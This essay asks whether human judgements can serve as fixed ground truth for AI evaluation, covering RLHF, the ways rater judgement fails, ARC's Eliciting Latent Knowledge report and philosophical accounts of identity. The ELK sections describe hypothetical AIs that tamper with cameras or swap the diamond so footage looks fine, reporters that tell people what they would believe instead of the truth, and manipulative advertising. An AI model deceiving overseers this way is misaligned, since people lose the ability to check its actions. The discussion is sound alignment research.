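# Whether human judgements can serve as a fixed ground truth for evaluating AI systems

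## What does it mean to treat human judgement as ground truth?

In machine learning, ground truth means the answers that developers treat as correct when they score a system's outputs. For a rain forecast, the ground truth is the next day's weather. Much of what people now want from AI systems has no such check, because no instrument measures whether a summary is faithful, a reply is helpful or a plan is safe. Developers therefore rely on raters, the people whose judgements they use to train, test or oversee a system, and count the system as right when it agrees with them.

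Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgements are involved at every stage of alignment training, which aims to make a system behave as people would prefer. They add that researchers have hardly examined the cognitive and social properties of these judgements.

### Where the judgements enter

The simplest way to treat human judgement as ground truth is to use human labels as the correct answers. Someone records that a photograph contains a bus, or an expert writes the key to a set of exam questions, and developers count how often a system's output matches. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people with AI models on 3,957 items from safety work, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. They scored both against reference answers, using only datasets with at least 90 per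 cent label accuracy and support from experts or curated answer keys. The human raters were therefore marked right or wrong by a standard that other people had written, checked or selected, and that could itself be wrong on up to one item in ten.

Preferences enter by a longer path. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then show people alternative answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. The usual formula for the middle step, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score *r* and sets

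P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A one-point lead gives answer A a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and a three-point lead gives it a 95 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so an answer with a high score is rated better than its rivals but may still be wrong. Lambert likewise notes that the chosen answer in the data is often not correct, and that sometimes every answer on offer is wrong.

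Approval here is a measurable proxy for what the developers want, and the reward model is a proxy for that approval. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, removes the rater by training on problems whose answers a program can check. People still write the problems and decide what the program will accept.

People also review finished work. They audit a model before release, read the code an agent has produced, or decide whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe. Developers increasingly use other language models as judges for this work, but the judges need checking too. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which several people rate each item, the evaluators merge the ratings into one "gold label", and the judge passes if it agrees with the gold labels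 often enough. Human judgement is therefore still the standard against which the model judges are evaluated.

### Three claims in one

Anyone who calls human judgement a fixed ground truth makes three claims. Each can be false even if the others are true, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

One assumption is that raters are competent to answer the questions they are given. Competence depends on both the person and the question, and people can judge well even when no one can state the rule. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example that people easily recognise a bus in an image, though it is hard to specify what makes a patch of pixels a bus. They contrast this with tasks they call hard to supervise, where human judgement about an output is systematically flawed. They think much research is hard to supervise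 in this sense, and cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves, without supporting evidence.

A further claim is that each question has an answer that does not depend on the rater's world-model, the internal picture a person or an AI uses to predict what will happen and infer what is out of sight. Every world-model uses some set of kinds, properties and relations, which is its ontology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* explains that computer scientists use the word for what someone assumes to exist in some domain for some purpose. It gives the example of two programs about drugs. One is meant to prevent harmful interactions and may contain few concepts from chemistry, while the other helps chemists synthesise drugs and may have no concept of an interaction. Neither ontology is mistaken,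 but the second has no direct way to express the question "do these two drugs interact?", so someone would have to build one from the concepts it does have. The claim of independence implies that such differences don't matter in any important way when a rater answers.

The remaining claim is that the standard stays valid over time and as developers optimise a system against it. Reinforcement learning was developed around rewards that are fixed functions, so the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. Human preferences, as Lambert notes, change over time, so they do not fit this assumption. Optimisation can also make a standard less valid even when preferences stay the same. Suppose that examiners mark essays well but slightly overrate long introductions. In the first year this hardly matters. Once schools have studied the marks and coach every pupil to write long introductions,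 the same examiners, marking in the same way, produce less accurate grades.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF makes a similar set of assumptions: that each person has a preference about the response, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal when people disagree. They focus on whether there is a preference to measure at all. The three claims above also cover questions that don't depend on preference, such as whether a program crashes.

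### Four ways a judgement can fail

Developers commonly respond to unreliable raters by hiring more of them and taking the average or majority rating. How much this helps depends on why the raters are unreliable.

Random noise is the easy case because averaging reduces it. A teacher adding up marks late at night may write 67 for 76, but another teacher, or the same one in the morning, would not repeat that slip. If the slips are independent and centred on the right answer, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so a hundred raters cut it to a tenth. The French mathematician Condorcet published a corresponding result for yes-or-no questions in 1785. His theorem, covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, applies to majority votes by competent, independent voters. If each of 101 people independently has a 60 per cent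 chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

A systematic error is a mistake that raters make predictably in the same kind of case. For example, people asked which of two glasses holds more tend to overrate the tall thin one. Averaging over more people does not remove this error, because they share it. If *b* is the shared error and *σ* is the standard deviation of the raters' individual errors, the expected squared error of an average over *n* independent ratings is b² + σ²/n, and only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. In a majority vote, adding people can make the result worse. If each of Condorcet's 101 voters has a 40 per cent chance of being right, as might happen with a misleading question, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. The panel is then much more likely to be wrong than a single voter, even though its verdict looks firmer.

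In an indeterminate case, the rater's concept does not fix an answer even when every fact is known. For example, measuring a stool's very low backrest to the millimetre does not settle whether the stool is a chair. Condorcet's theorem assumes that one alternative is objectively correct, and that premise fails here. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call it the main metaphysical assumption of all such results. A vote on the stool shows how many people would call it a chair, but it cannot uncover a further fact about whether they are right.

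Such cases can also go unnoticed in ordinary data. Suppose a hundred raters all think that a comment could reasonably count as toxic or as not toxic, but the form allows only one answer, and 70 of them tick "toxic". The tally would be the same if 70 raters were sure that the comment is toxic and 30 were sure that it is not. Guerdan and colleagues write the tally as O = F(Eθ), where θ is the share of raters who consider each set of answers reasonable, E captures lapses of attention, and F captures how people pick one answer when several seem acceptable. Evaluators normally see only O, and cannot work back to θ without knowing E and F.

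These cases differ from those in which a right answer may exist but nobody can find it. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of predicting neurological recovery after cardiac arrest, deals with unknowable labels, which can only be filled in by making arbitrary choices or assumptions that no one can verify. Developers face a similar practical problem in both kinds of case, since they have no principled way to choose the label.

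Raters can also change over time. Someone who gives up sugar for a month may find the tea they used to enjoy too sweet, and neither judgement is a mistake. Raters who work through hundreds of examples in a row may shift in the same way, although the usual training method treats each of their choices as independent. If raters drift in unrelated directions, the drift is just more noise and pooling their ratings cancels some of it, but if they drift together, the average drifts too. Raters can also become worse at judging. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) considers raters whose capacity for oversight has degraded and argues that training on their approval would reward the conditions that made them ineffective. On that argument, approval can serve oversight only if someone audits it against independent measures.

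Averaging therefore removes only one of the four kinds of failure, random noise, and only when raters have an underlying opinion for the noise to vary around. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for the answers people give, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant, on matters about which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that some ratings of AI outputs are of this kind. Averaging a thousand such ratings would produce a precise mean that doesn't measure anyone's view. How often raters fail in each of the four ways varies a good deal with the task.

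### Evidence and constitution

The four failures threaten some judgements more than others, because a judgement can either track the right answer or constitute it. When a programmer says that some code has no bugs, her judgement is evidence about a fact that was settled before she looked, and an input that crashes the program can show that she is wrong. When she says that she likes a poem, her judgement (or the liking it reports) is what makes the answer right. She may have read carelessly, and she may feel differently tomorrow, but a cleverer observer could not overrule her by finding some further fact about whether she likes it. Plato has Socrates raise a similar question about piety, asking whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

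Lambert illustrates the contrast with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different language model. A reader asked which poem is better has no correct answer to look up, whereas a reader asked who is the president of the United States can be plainly wrong. RLHF treats both questions the same way. The reward model receives a record of which answer was preferred, but the record doesn't show whether the question had a correct answer.

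A useful test is to ask what would convince a rater that she had made a mistake. For many of the questions that matter in training, facts could settle only part of the answer. Whether a response is helpful is partly factual, since advice that does not work helps nobody. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each can be consistent, and fact-checking would not resolve their disagreement. Even whether a program has a bug can depend on what its users wanted. A crash is clearly a bug, but slowness on rare inputs may be a bug or merely a limitation, depending on those wants. In 2021, alignment researchers disputed whether a diamond in a guarded vault is still "the same diamond". This is phrased as a question about the vault, but part of the dispute was over how much of the answer comes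 from the person asking.

Questions that are partly factual and partly matters of taste cause the most trouble, because each way of simplifying them leads to a different mistake. A developer who treats them as purely factual will count every disagreement with the raters as an error, even when the system has only drawn the boundary of a concept in a different place. Treating them purely as matters of taste leaves the developer with no way to say that the raters were fooled.

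### The case for the human standard

The strongest argument for keeping human judgement as the standard is that people build AI systems to serve people. *bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, a post about a keynote that Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute gave in October 2025, starts from the same broad framing, in which alignment means ensuring that AI systems do what humans want. If that is the aim, a measure of success that no person would endorse, even after reflection, measures the wrong thing. Benchmarks, software tests and physical measurements also depend on human judgement, because someone had to decide that they captured what mattered. Anyone who rejects a rater's verdict in favour of one of these is relying on another person's judgement, usually an earlier and more careful one.

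Lambert observes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, so a rater can usefully supervise a system that writes better than she does. Despite their criticism, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many rating tasks, especially those with a clear difference in quality between two responses, plausibly meet the conditions under which pooled ratings recover a real signal.

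The argument from purpose establishes that people have authority over what to measure, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that they are right about each case. A doctor can choose to measure fever with a thermometer, but she doesn't choose the reading, and if she guesses a temperature by hand, she can be wrong by the standard she adopted. People also want different things from AI systems. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Shi and colleagues recruited their 416 raters from a pool of AI taskers on Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants. Such raters may be competent to judge whether an agent's plan is unsafe without having any particular standing to decide what the system's users, or the people its actions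 affect, should accept.

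## What was the dispute about "the same diamond"?

The diamond sits in an imaginary building called the SmartVault. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses this example to explain an open problem studied at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. The argument over whether the diamond is "the same" took place in the comments on the report.

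### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI does. The core of this AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage gets high predicted ratings.

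People can follow a simple plan, such as shutting a door on a thief. Many of the AI's plans are far too complicated to follow, so the raters can judge only the footage. Some of these plans protect the diamond. Others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. The owner could install more cameras. The authors thought many independent sensors were a sensible precaution, but they did not want safety to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and the owner would be buying equipment to protect the diamond from the AI meant to guard it.

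They looked instead to the predictor. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, it must contain, in some form, information about what happened to the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting an AI to report facts of this kind. Developers would add a component called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

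Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. One uses direct translation, mapping the AI's own picture of the situation into the rater's concepts, while the other uses human simulation, predicting what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only where a person would be fooled, and nobody can supply reliable training answers in those cases.

Mistakes by the raters make the problem worse, because a human simulator reproduces any systematic error in the training answers and so scores better than an honest reporter. For most of the report, Christiano and colleagues assume that the training answers contain no errors. In an appendix, they consider how to collect a billion answers without a mistake, and think it might be achievable if raters take great care, decline to judge when unsure, and have an AI critic to point out how they could be wrong.

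### Narrow questions

ARC also required honest answers from the reporter only on narrow questions, which ARC assumed the state of the world settles without further deliberation by the person asking. "Is the diamond in the room?" is meant to be such a question, unlike "How good are the consequences of this plan?" When ARC later offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new training strategies, its *Prizes for ELK proposals* gave the goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it.

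The restriction shaped how the researchers tested training strategies. One person proposed a strategy, and another tried to describe a possible world in which it would fail. For a failure to count, the model had to understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and know that it was wrong. In a footnote, the researchers contrast two robberies that nobody can detect. In one, a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and takes the real one. In the other, someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. The researchers call the quick swap a central example of robbery and the slow replacement a non-central one, and they wanted their counterexamples to be central.

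### The exchange in the comments

ARC announced the report on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and invited questions throughout December. The announcement described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. One commenter, apparently Ramana Kumar, who took up the same point later in the thread, asked which of two problems ARC meant to solve. In Problem 1, the observations leave something out, so a rater cannot tell a good state of the world from a bad one that looks good. An example is a theft hidden by a hacked camera. In Problem 2, the world has become so strange that the rater would need further judgement and deliberation to decide what the answer should be. This might be the case for a diamond that a machine has vaporised and regrown from the same carbon.

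Cotra replied that the paper left Problem 2 aside, except that it allowed for thefts carried out by means humans could not understand, as long as they could understand the outcome. A robber might use technology that no one could explain to the owner, but the owner would still understand that the diamond was no longer in the room.

Xu was less sure that the two problems were separate. He wanted the AI to answer questions about the diamond however alien the world became, and he did not think the answers would need further deliberation. They would be roughly the answers people would give if the sensors were working as intended. On his account, a question is narrow when every state of the world settles it, and there is no ambiguity about whether a state "really contains a diamond". He suggested treating this lack of ambiguity as an empirical claim about diamonds, which could turn out to be false.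 The same claim would be false of clouds, since after an hour of drifting and merging there may be no answer to whether the cloud over a hill is the one that was there before.

Christiano agreed that the commenter's distinction was real but did not want to sort whole states of the world into those people understand and those they don't. He said ambiguity depends on the particular property and the particular state, so one state can leave some questions clear and others unclear. Although a person's predictions will nearly always be much worse than the AI's, he thought there is sometimes a definite thing in the world that people refer to when they say the diamond is sitting there and nothing weird has happened to it.

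Charlie Steiner objected to Xu's claim. He argued that if it matters how people define "the same diamond", then assuming that the sameness is "out there in the diamond" will cause trouble, especially if anything is searching for cases where the details of the human definition make a difference. He accused ARC of treating the real world as "a perturbative approximation to the platonic realm". In physics, a perturbative method solves an idealised problem exactly and then adds small corrections. Steiner thought ARC had taken a perfectly sharp concept of sameness as the ideal case and was treating the messiness of human judgement as a small correction to it.

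He pursued the same idea in the essay series *Reducing Goodhart*, whose title refers to the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimizes for it. The essay *Goodhart: Endgame* argues that people are physical systems without a fixed set of preferences. Anyone who wants to infer what people prefer must first choose a model of them and their surroundings, and should choose it by learning how they want to be modelled.

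Kumar doubted a different part of Xu's reply. Xu had said that whether a state contains a diamond is unambiguous, although it could be ambiguous whether a person could detect the diamond from any set of observations. Kumar replied that these were the same ambiguity, unless Xu was leaving some observations out. Looking at something usually involves acting on the world. If tiny robots are filtering what a person sees, the person might have to disable them before making the observations that would settle the matter. Some of these actions may be impossible, and Kumar thought it would help to restate the claim without words like "can" and "possible".

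Christiano replied that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but said it was easy to construct cases in which the diamond has definitely stayed in the room (or definitely hasn't) and yet no sequence of human actions would reveal which. He had toy universes in mind, and an appendix to the report describes one. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The imaginary people in this universe see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and from these numbers they infer that the world contains various kinds of object. The AI models the cells directly. Each kind of object corresponds to an exact pattern of cells, so whether a given object is at a given place has a definite answer even when the people cannot work it out.

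The toy universe shows that a fact can be definite but undetectable, which is enough to answer Kumar's doubt in its general form. It gives much less support to Xu's claim about diamonds, because its inventors wrote the list that matches objects to patterns, and nobody has such a list for "diamond", let alone for "the same diamond". Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they cannot say precisely what functions for translating an AI's concepts into human ones should do, or even why such functions should exist.

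Christiano did not think that this delayed the research. ARC used its notion of ambiguity only to decide whether a counterexample was fair, and the existing counterexamples were so far from borderline that ARC could judge them without an exact definition. He said it would become important to make the concepts more precise if every remaining failure were a borderline case. He also allowed that precise definitions might help in finding a solution, and that the current counterexamples might have unnoticed faults.

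### Two policies for relying on people

Steiner accepted a narrow approach in which people are taken to be basically competent at some set of judgements and an AI supplies the knowledge those judgements need. He objected to assuming that people are competent at all judgements of interest and keeping that assumption until something goes wrong.

Engineers rely on an instrument only in the range where it has been tested, and this policy treats people the same way. A thermometer tested between 0 and 100 degrees may work well at 500, but no one should count on it. The tested range for people may be too small to be useful, because showing that raters are competent requires knowing the right answers independently, and that mostly happens in ordinary situations. Xu expected that the world might become strange much faster than people could come to understand it. An owner who accepted only well-tested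 judgements would then have none for the plans she most needed to check. She could refuse to run those plans, but Christiano and colleagues worry that if such plans work very well, someone will have strong incentives to deploy them despite the risks.

Presuming competence avoids that problem because it gives an answer in every case, and many concepts do stretch surprisingly far. Someone who has never heard of a hologram can still understand that the diamond is gone and only an image of it remains. But a policy of presuming competence "until something goes wrong" corrects itself only if somebody notices the failure. ARC's hard cases include tampering so complete that no later action would reveal it, so nobody would have a reason to withdraw the presumption. If the diamond's atoms are slowly replaced, there may not even be a mistake to discover. If replacing the diamond were easier than defending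 it, the search could settle on replacement, and the owner would learn that her concept had a gap only after the AI had used it.

ARC's training proposal falls between these policies. The reporter would learn only from situations that people feel confident judging. This resembles relying on tested competence, except that confident people can be wrong. The reporter would then have to apply what it had learned to situations that no person could judge.

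Steiner's objection therefore doesn't affect ARC's negative results. If a training strategy produces a reporter that hides a quick swap, the strategy has failed, regardless of what role atoms play in a diamond's identity. Steiner and ARC disagree about what would follow if a strategy succeeded. Christiano and colleagues write that if they could find no unambiguous failures, that might be good enough to deploy an AI safely. For Steiner, passing every clear test would provide little evidence about the unclear cases, which an optimiser might have reason to seek out.

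### Asking why it looks the same

The report deals with some of the unclear cases by changing the question. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no notion of a lasting object. Its owner asks whether this is the same chair he was sitting on a minute ago. In the normal case the AI should say yes, because "being the same chair" is part of how the owner explains why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05. Now suppose someone has replaced the chair with an identical one. The new chair looks the same because that person chose it to match, so it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

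That statement is just as wrong if someone replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time during the minute. People may disagree about whether the result is the same chair, as philosophers do about the ship of Theseus, but they can still know that something has happened. The authors say they don't much care whether such a ship is the same ship. They care about telling apart the explanations of why it looks the same. In the diamond's case, an honest AI could report that someone has been replacing the atoms and let the owner decide what that means to her.

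They take the same approach to a strawberry that an AI has made from scratch. It may be ambiguous whether the object on the plate counts as a strawberry, but an ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant. This history eventually leads back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange, and there is no ambiguity about that plant.

Asking about causes makes the slow swap much less troubling, but the answer still depends on the rater's world-model. "Nothing has happened to it" is literally false of every chair, since a chair sheds molecules and warms and cools all day. People who say it mean that nothing they count as an event has happened to the chair, and what they count as an event depends on how they picture the world. The report accepts some of this dependence. Suppose someone asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and a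 tiny machine in his brain makes him say 7. People have no explanation for such a choice beyond chance, so the report would let the AI call it random. If a machine makes Bob say that Paris is the capital of France, the AI may not report that he said so because he learned it at school, since people do have that explanation for the answer and here it would be false. The machine could be the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what people use their own model of the world to explain.

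### Leaving the hard questions to later selves

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow questions, such as whether an object is still where it was, are enough for safety, even though people want AI systems to help with much more. If AI systems can keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. If it becomes ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI never has to give the right answer in the ambiguous case.

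"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sketches how this could guide an AI's choices. A person uses ELK to ask about herself over the next 24 hours in each future the AI is considering. Perhaps she gets dinner if the AI locks the door and misses it otherwise, so she prefers to hand her decisions to the version of herself who ate. That later self chooses a successor in the same way, and so on for many steps, with the AI predicting each choice. The AI then chooses its present action by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like the result. At each step, the person judges only nearby, ordinary matters. Questions about the distant future, such as whether some alien form of life matters morally, go to people who have had time to think about them.

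The AI would need to keep people safe, acquire resources and influence on their behalf, and understand that they would be unhappy to find themselves powerless. It would not need to know in detail what those distant people will believe. The authors list several assumptions behind this hope: it must be fairly easy to keep people safe while the AI pursues its more complex plans, people must be content for AI systems mostly to wait while humans work out what is good, and everyone in the chain must think reasonably well.

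Small errors could still add up along the chain. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of going astray, only about 37 per cent of chains would still be on course after a hundred steps. Christiano and colleagues consider this sort of risk unavoidable because, even without AI, people decide each day what kind of person to be tomorrow and rely on the same succession of selves.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concedes a more serious limit in detecting subtle manipulation. ELK could tell whether people are really safe or have died and only appear safe on camera, but it could not distinguish background noise from a clever plan that works for reasons the person doesn't understand, since the reporter may describe both as chance. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for a man to watch. Five years later,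 the man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. He has eaten every day and nobody has hurt him, so each of his earlier selves had good reason to trust the next, and he sincerely approves of the outcome. A more ambitious form of ELK might reveal whether something he would not approve of had influenced his decision, but according to the report, its methods probably could not achieve this.

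Their proposed workaround relies on the fact that this kind of manipulation is rare unless someone selects for it. Before watching anything, the man had no strong preference among the many advertisements he might have seen. Suppose a thousand of them seemed equally acceptable to him. If 999 of the thousand versions of him that resulted from watching them thought a world full of paperclips was a bad outcome, the AI could discount the one who disagreed without knowing how the advertisement worked.

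To make this comparison, the AI would have to answer questions about what might have happened if it or its adversaries had acted differently, and the authors are unsure whether it could. Taking the average can also give the wrong answer. Suppose people reason well only in ordinary air, and most other mixtures of gases would slowly drive them mad. Madness would then be the typical result across all possible atmospheres. The authors would give more weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to, which requires the AI to judge which new conditions are most like the old ones.

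## Does sameness lie in the object or in the rater's concepts?

Suppose the SmartVault's owner asks whether the diamond on the pedestal is the same as yesterday's. She may be asking whether it is exactly like yesterday's diamond, as two copies of a newspaper are alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity. Or she may be asking whether it *is* yesterday's diamond, so that she has seen only one stone over the two days, which they call numerical identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* explains that qualitative identity comes in degrees, since two poodles are more alike than a poodle and a Great Dane. Numerical identity has no degrees, and a thing has it only with itself. A jeweller could tell the owner how alike two stones are, but she could not show with her instruments that this stone is yesterday's, because a perfect duplicate would pass every test.

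### Identity as a plain fact

On the classical view, numerical identity is the relation that everything has to itself and to nothing else. It obeys Leibniz's Law, which says that if x and y are identical, whatever is true of x is true of y:

x = y → (φ(x) → φ(y)), for any property φ.

People mostly use the law in reverse. If the burglar is left-handed and the suspect is not, they are two people.

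Change seems to break the law that identical things share all their properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) gives the example of two photographs of a dog called Oscar, one as a puppy and one in old age. Only the old dog has a grey muzzle, yet both photographs show the same dog. Most philosophers accept one of two solutions. Some attach a date to each property, so Oscar can lack a grey muzzle in one year and have one in another without contradiction. Others hold that Oscar extends through time as he does through space, and that the photographs show different parts of him. Both solutions allow the same diamond to be dusty on Monday and clean on Tuesday.

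People's concepts play no part in the classical definition of identity. The American philosopher David Lewis thought that identity itself posed no problems, because any puzzle about it could be restated without the word. For example, asking whether the same person can have different bodies at different times is just asking whether a person can have different bodies at different times. Likewise, "Is it the same diamond once all its atoms have gone?" becomes "Can a diamond outlast its atoms?" That is a question about diamonds, but restating it this way leaves open how much the answer depends on the stones and how much on what people mean by "diamond".

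### The same what?

The philosopher Peter Geach held that "the same" means nothing until somebody supplies a general term, as in "the same ship" or "the same diamond". *Identity and Cardinality* (Alston and Bennett, 1984) quotes a passage in which he calls it a "fragmentary expression". On his theory of relative identity, x and y can be the same F but different Gs.

One of Geach's arguments concerns a cat called Tibbles, who has at least 1,000 hairs and is the only cat on the mat. For each hair, there is a mass of tissue consisting of all of Tibbles except that hair. If someone plucked the hair out, what remained would clearly be a cat. Plucking a hair does not create a cat, so that mass must have been one already. So there are at least 1,001 cats on the mat, unless Tibbles and all these overlapping masses are the same cat, as Geach concluded. His opponents can reply that no part of a cat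 is a cat.

In *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity*, David Wiggins (1967) agreed that "the same what?" is always a fair question, but denied that different answers to it could lead to conflicting verdicts. His proof uses only Leibniz's Law, which says that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Suppose that yesterday's stone and today's are the same gem, and that yesterday's stone is a lump of carbon. Yesterday's stone is the same lump as itself, so by Leibniz's Law today's stone is also the same lump as yesterday's. It is therefore contradictory to say that today's stone is the same gem but a different lump.

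Supporters of relative identity must give up the unrestricted law, and most do. Wiggins objected that they would then need a weaker principle to explain why people can ordinarily replace one name of a thing with another, and that such a principle is extraordinarily hard to formulate. *Relativizing identity* (Molto, 2019) defends the theory against the charge that it cannot make sense of basic semantic notions.

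Wiggins also had to explain why people say things that sound like relative identity. Some examples only confuse tenses. If John Doe was a dunce at school and is now Lord Mayor of London, the Lord Mayor *was* the same boy as the dunce, though he is no longer a boy. Calling them the same human being but not the same boy overlooks that "boy" names only a phase of his life. Other examples involve what a thing is made of, such as a river that is the same from day to day although its water has flowed out to sea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wiggins answers that things of different kinds can occupy the same place at the same time. On this view, the pedestal holds both a diamond and a collection of carbon atoms, which coincide now but may not later. Critics find it extravagant to count two physical objects where there seems to be one.

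This gives concepts a limited role. The owner needs the concept of a diamond to know which of the coinciding things she is following, but whether that thing survives does not depend on her. In *Sameness and Substance Renewed*, Wiggins describes singling out a thing x as dividing up reality "in such a way as to discover x there". An attempt can fail, because what it takes to single something out depends on what the thing is. He insists that persistence through change "is not make-believe".

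The American logician W. V. Quine gave language a larger role. In a language whose speakers had no way to distinguish two people with the same income, "has the same income as" would obey all the rules for "is identical with". Geach concluded from such examples that there is no absolute identity, only indistinguishability within a given language. Quine proposed instead that we could interpret the speakers as talking about income groups, for which having the same income is identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this interpretation would change what the words refer to, but not the circumstances in which each sentence is true.

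A full record of when people call their sentences true therefore need not show which objects they are talking about, or how many. Labels made from camera footage have a similar limit. If the footage shows only what a stone looks like, a rater who means "the same diamond" and one who means "a diamond exactly like it" may give identical labels every time.

Things can differ even for someone who cannot express the difference. Quine and Geach had to start their example with distinct people whom the poorer language failed to tell apart. Similarly, if someone with better instruments can distinguish two stones that the owner cannot, there were already two stones before anyone distinguished them.

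### Five nights in the vault

These views can be tried on five things that might happen to the diamond overnight. In each case, the owner finds a perfect diamond on the pedestal in the morning and knows exactly what has happened. She could apply three criteria:

- Unbroken existence: a continuous path through space and time links yesterday's diamond to this stone, with a diamond at every point along it.
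- Same matter: the stone consists of the same atoms.
- Same qualities: the stone is exactly like yesterday's, down to the arrangement of its atoms.

| What happened overnight | Unbroken existence | Same matter | Same qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guard moved the diamond to another room and returned it | Same | Same | Same |
| A thief swapped it for an exact duplicate | Different | Different | Same |
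| A machine took it apart and rebuilt it from the same atoms | Different | Same | Same |
| A machine replaced its atoms one by one | Same | Different | Same |
| A machine replaced its atoms one by one and made a second stone from the old ones: the stone on the pedestal | Same | Different | Same |
| The stone made from the old atoms | Different | Same | Same |

The guard's errand causes no difficulty. The thief's swap shows why sameness of qualities cannot be the criterion of numerical identity, since the original and the duplicate have the same qualities but are two stones. Sameness of qualities is also the only one of the three criteria that a single look through a camera could check.

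A perfectly detailed photograph of the vault could look the same whether or not a thief had swapped the diamond overnight. The two cases differ in where the stone on the pedestal came from and where yesterday's stone went. If the state of the world determines whether it is the same diamond, that state must therefore include the past, or at least the identities of individual atoms. Tracking atoms raises the same problem, because two carbon atoms can be as alike as two perfect diamonds. To say that today's stone contains "the same atoms" as yesterday's is to say that each atom has its own unbroken history.

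When the machine takes the diamond apart and rebuilds it, the matter stays the same but the diamond's existence is interrupted, because no diamond exists while the atoms are loose. Whether it is the same diamond therefore depends on which criterion the rater uses. In everyday life, people usually judge such cases by matter, so a soldier who strips and reassembles his rifle is said to have the same rifle. But the comparison may not apply to the diamond, because a stripped rifle is still a set of recognisable rifle parts, whereas loose carbon atoms could as easily have become pencil lead.

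If the machine replaces the atoms one by one, the verdicts are reversed, and everyday practice seems to support the new verdicts. A garage that replaces a car's parts is repairing the car, not manufacturing a new one. The argument for this is simple. Replacing one atom surely leaves the owner with the same diamond. Identity is transitive (if a is b and b is c, then a is c), so a one-carat diamond, which contains about 10²² atoms, must still be the same diamond after 10²² such replacements.

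An argument adapted from the American philosopher Saul Kripke supports the opposite conclusion. When the owner's diamond formed, a second one could have formed elsewhere from the very atoms that the machine would later put in. Those would plainly have been two diamonds. The stone now on the pedestal has the same atoms in the same arrangement as that second diamond, so it seems to be that diamond. If things that are distinct in one possible situation are distinct in all of them, the stone is not the owner's. Kripke's own reasoning concerned only what a thing could originally have been made of, and he said that change over time was irrelevant to it.

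The last case is a version of the Ship of Theseus. Plutarch reports that philosophers disagreed about whether a ship remained the same after all its planks had been replaced. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes added a man who keeps the old planks and builds a second ship from them. Each ship now has a claim to be the original, but two ships cannot both be the original. Relative identity is little help in choosing between them. A supporter can say that the repaired ship is the same ship as the original but a different collection of planks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this does not show why the repaired ship has the better claim.

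Some philosophers would count the best candidate as the original and, in a tie, neither. For the diamond, this means that the stone on the pedestal would have been the original if the machine had thrown the old atoms away, but is not because the machine made a second stone from them in another room. What happens to the old atoms shouldn't affect whether the stone on the pedestal is the original.

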